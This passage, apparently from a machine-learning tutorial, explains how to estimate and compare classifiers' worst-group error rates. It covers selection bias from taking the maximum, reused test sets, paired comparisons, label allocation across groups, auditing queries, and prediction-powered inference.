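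The bias in the highest measured risk grows with the number of groups. With 200 test labels per group and a true risk of 10% in every group, the highest measured risk averages about 11.2% for two groups, 13.3% for ten and 14.6% for 40. The bias almost disappears when one group has a far higher true risk than the rest.

The learner can split the test set, use one half to find the group with the highest measured risk, and measure that group's risk again on the other half. The second measurement is unbiased for the chosen group but may understate the worst-group risk if another group is actually worse. On average, the true worst-group risk therefore lies between this second measurement and the simple maximum of the measured group risks.

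For a safe upper limit on the worst-group risk, the learner can calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for each group and report the highest. This needs no correction for the number of groups, because the highest limit is at least as high as the limit for the group whose true risk is highest. In the ten-group example, the reported limit is typically about 17%, or about 12% with 2,000 labels per group.

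The identity of the worst group is often less certain than its risk. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) examines prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. When each of four groups had its own threshold, the group that most often had the worst result did so in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely to be worst. The paper therefore reports the worst group's result without naming the group.

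### Why a reused comparison set flatters the classifier

Reusing the comparison set has the opposite effect, making risk estimates too low on average. Suppose a group's true risk is 10% and its first estimate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%. If the estimate is 12%, the group looks worst off and the learner buys enough new labels to double its comparison set. The estimate from the new labels averages 10%, which brings the combined estimate down to 11% on average. If the first estimate is 8%, the learner buys labels elsewhere and the estimate stays at 8%. The final estimate therefore averages 9.5%, half a percentage point too low, even though every label came from a random member of the group.

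Choosing between classifiers by their measured error can also make the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose 20 successive classifiers all have a true error of 10% on one group, and the learner keeps the one with the lowest error on the same 200 comparison examples. If the 20 measurements were independent, the chosen classifier's measured error would average about 6%. Successive classifiers share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but even with a correlation of 0.75 between measurements, the average would be about 8%.

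These downward biases do not necessarily cancel the upward bias of the maximum. The uniform deviation bound accounts for reuse of the test set, but it is too wide to be useful at this scale. It is safer to fix the test set's size in advance and leave the set unused until the classifier is final.

### Comparing two classifiers

Confirming a small gain takes many labels. On the census data, worst-group accuracy was 80.1% for the optimistic algorithm and 79.7% for natural shares. If each classifier were tested on an independent sample, a test at the usual 5% level would need nearly 80,000 people per sample to detect a difference of this size about half the time, and about 158,000 per sample to detect it 80% of the time.

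Testing both classifiers on the same people requires a much smaller sample, since anyone they both judge correctly, or both misjudge, has no effect on the difference between them. Suppose exactly one classifier is correct for 2% of the group. In a sample of 4,800, that is about 96 people, of whom the better classifier judges about 58 correctly and the other about 38. The difference of 20 is about twice its standard error, √96 ≈ 10. So 4,800 people give the same assurance as two separate samples of nearly 80,000 each. If exactly one classifier were correct for 10% of the group, the comparison would require about 24,000 people.

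When two binary classifiers disagree about a person, exactly one of them is right. The learner can therefore run both on 4,800 unlabelled people from the group and buy labels only for the 96 on whom they disagree. Those labels show which classifier is better for the group, but not how high either one's risk is. Comparing two sampling rules, rather than two particular classifiers, requires repeating the whole data collection several times, because each rule's results vary between runs.

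### Dividing test labels among the groups

Splitting the test labels evenly among groups gives the least precise estimates for groups with error rates nearest 50%. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, study how to divide a fixed number of labels to estimate every group's mean. If σ_g is the standard deviation of the outcome in group g, an average over n_g labels has variance σ_g²/n_g. Allocating labels in proportion to σ_g minimises the total variance, while allocating them in proportion to σ_g² minimises the largest variance.

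If each prediction is scored as right or wrong, the variance σ_g² is r(1 − r), where r is the group's error rate. The table shows 1,000 test labels divided between a group with 5% error and a group with 30% error.

| Goal | Labels (5% group / 30% group) | 95% margin, 5% group | 95% margin, 30% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 500 / 500 | ±1.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| Smallest total variance | 322 / 678 | ±2.4 points | ±3.5 points |
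| Smallest largest variance | 184 / 816 | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |

The learner doesn't know σ_g in advance. The Variance-UCB rule estimates it along the way. For the last goal in the table, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each group's standard deviation from its labels so far, and add a margin that shrinks like 1/√n_g.
2. Square the result and divide it by n_g, which gives a cautious estimate of the variance of the group's average.
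3. Buy one label from the group with the highest value, then return to step 1. A group with no labels yet goes first.

For outcomes such as mistakes, which have a limited range, Aznag and colleagues prove that after a large number m of labels, the expected largest variance exceeds the best possible by a fraction of at most about

4√3 × R × √(k ln(m)/m).

R compares the constants in the margins with the true standard deviations and is at least 1. Earlier guarantees became useless when one group's outcomes hardly varied, as when a classifier almost never errs on that group. This guarantee remains useful in that case, which settles a question open since 2011.

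The guarantee is still loose for small test sets. With two groups and 1,000 labels, it allows an excess of at least 81%, while an equal split in the example above is only 63% worse than the best one. With 100,000 labels and R = 1, the allowed excess falls to about 10%.

Poor early estimates can also cause the rule to misallocate labels. If the classifier has a 10% error rate on a group, there is a 12% chance that it makes no mistakes on the group's first 20 labelled examples, which makes the group's estimated standard deviation zero. The margin gives some protection against this. Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, add more protection by first dividing a fixed share of the labels evenly among the groups, although they aim to estimate the average for the whole population.

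Variance-UCB evens out the precision of the groups' error estimates and is not designed to find the worst-off group. Once the intervals show that the 5% group is clearly better off than the 30% group, more test labels from the 5% group add no information about the worst-group risk. The rule also brings back a mild form of the flattering bias, because below 50% error a group with a higher estimated error also has a higher estimated variance and so receives more labels. A learner can avoid both problems by using a small pilot to rule out the clearly better-off groups and set the split, then calculating the final error rates only from labels bought afterwards.

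### Auditing several groups with few queries

An outside auditor may be able to query a classifier without having a copy of it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose ALeBi, a method for measuring the largest gap between groups' rates of positive predictions. Each query contains one person from every group, and the classifier's owner reveals only how the predictions differ. The auditor keeps a set of candidate descriptions of those differences, sends only queries for which the candidates imply different answers, and discards the candidates that don't match the owner's answers.

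After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally had a much smaller estimation error than sampling each group directly or reconstructing the classifier, though reconstruction was sometimes almost exact. Ajarra and Basu do not report how many queries the method saves at a given precision. They also tested a version designed for cases where the owner falsifies answers. On the COMPAS data with a linear classifier, that version's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the attack probability was 40%.

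The method has limited use for a learner who owns the classifier, since positive-prediction rates need no labels and reveal nothing about mistakes.

### Combining predictions with human labels

Prediction-powered inference can reduce the need for true labels. A second model predicts how likely the classifier is to be wrong about each person in a group. The learner then buys labels for a random sample and uses them to correct the average prediction. If the predicted error averages 8% over the whole group, but the labelled sample has a predicted error of 9% and an actual error of 11%, the corrected estimate is 8% + 2% = 10%. The correction removes the second model's systematic error. The method saves labels if the gap between predicted and actual mistakes varies less than the mistakes themselves.

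Kawano and colleagues tested this on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, estimating a language model's accuracy on each type from about 27 graded answers. The weak predictor was whether one earlier model, a mathematics specialist, had answered the question correctly, and the strong predictor was the share of many earlier models that had answered it correctly. The table gives the typical error of the estimates in percentage points.

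| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Predictions at full weight | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Predictions with a tuned weight | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned weight, with pooling across types | **7.2** | **5.9** |

At full weight, the weak predictor made the estimates worse than those from labels alone, and tuning its weight prevented this. Pooling pulls each type's estimate towards a value that is forecast from the predictor's average and from related types, and the pull is strongest where labels are few. With the strong predictor, the full method was about as precise as using 1.8 times as many labels without a predictor or pooling.

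The domains in this test were types of question, and pooling carries a particular risk when they are groups of people. It counteracts the upward bias of the maximum, but if a small group is much worse off than forecast, pooling makes it look better off than it is. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) instead uses labels from related groups to improve the predictions, then corrects them within each group using that group's own labels.

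The learner can also choose whom to label, provided that everyone has a known chance of selection. Someone with a 20% chance then counts five times, which removes the bias that makes ordinary actively chosen labels unsuitable for testing. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) calculate the selection chances that should give the most precise final estimate. When they used chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40, random labelling without predictions would have needed nearly three times as many labels to be about as precise. That figure is for a ratio between two groups, so the saving could differ for worst-group risk.

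None of these savings is reliable if the second model is trained on the same labels used to correct it. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), reusing labels this way produced 95% intervals that contained the truth only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, which trains the model on one part of the labels and corrects it on another, raised the figure to 94.0%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed for a test of this kind, which reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

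### Diagnosing a failed run

Some failures show up in the record of shares and risks before the final test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A group's share keeps rising while its risk stays flat | Noisy labels, missing features or too simple a class of classifiers | Train a more flexible model on that group alone. If its error is no lower, look for better features or consider the regret target |
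| Shares differ greatly between random seeds | Unlucky early estimates, or shares that hardly affect the risk | Compare worst-group risk across seeds. If it also differs, enlarge the starting sample or widen the margin |
| A gain in training is absent on test data | Too few labels from the group, or a reused comparison set | Buy new labels from that group and measure again on unused data |
| Other groups get worse | A trade-off within the shared classifier | Check that the worst-group risk is falling. If it isn't, restore the earlier mixture by reweighting or try a more flexible class |
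| An easy group's share will not fall below a fixed level | Too much random exploration | Lower γ |

When a group's risk looks flat, the learner can check whether it has stopped falling by retraining with a random half of that group's labels removed, keeping the group's total weight the same, and comparing the new classifier with the full one on the same test people. If the reducible error shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the group's number of labels, doubling the labels will lower the risk by about 70% as much as going from half the labels to all of them did.

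A learner who has paid for only one run can't repeat it with new seeds, but can estimate instability by replaying the sampling rule on random halves of the labels already bought. These replays overstate the instability somewhat because their budgets are smaller.

An apparent drop in another group's accuracy may be noise. Suppose the previous and current classifiers disagree about 60 people in that group's test set, and the previous one is right about 35 of them and the current one about 25. The difference of 10 is 1.3 standard errors, which is too little evidence to justify changing the mixture.
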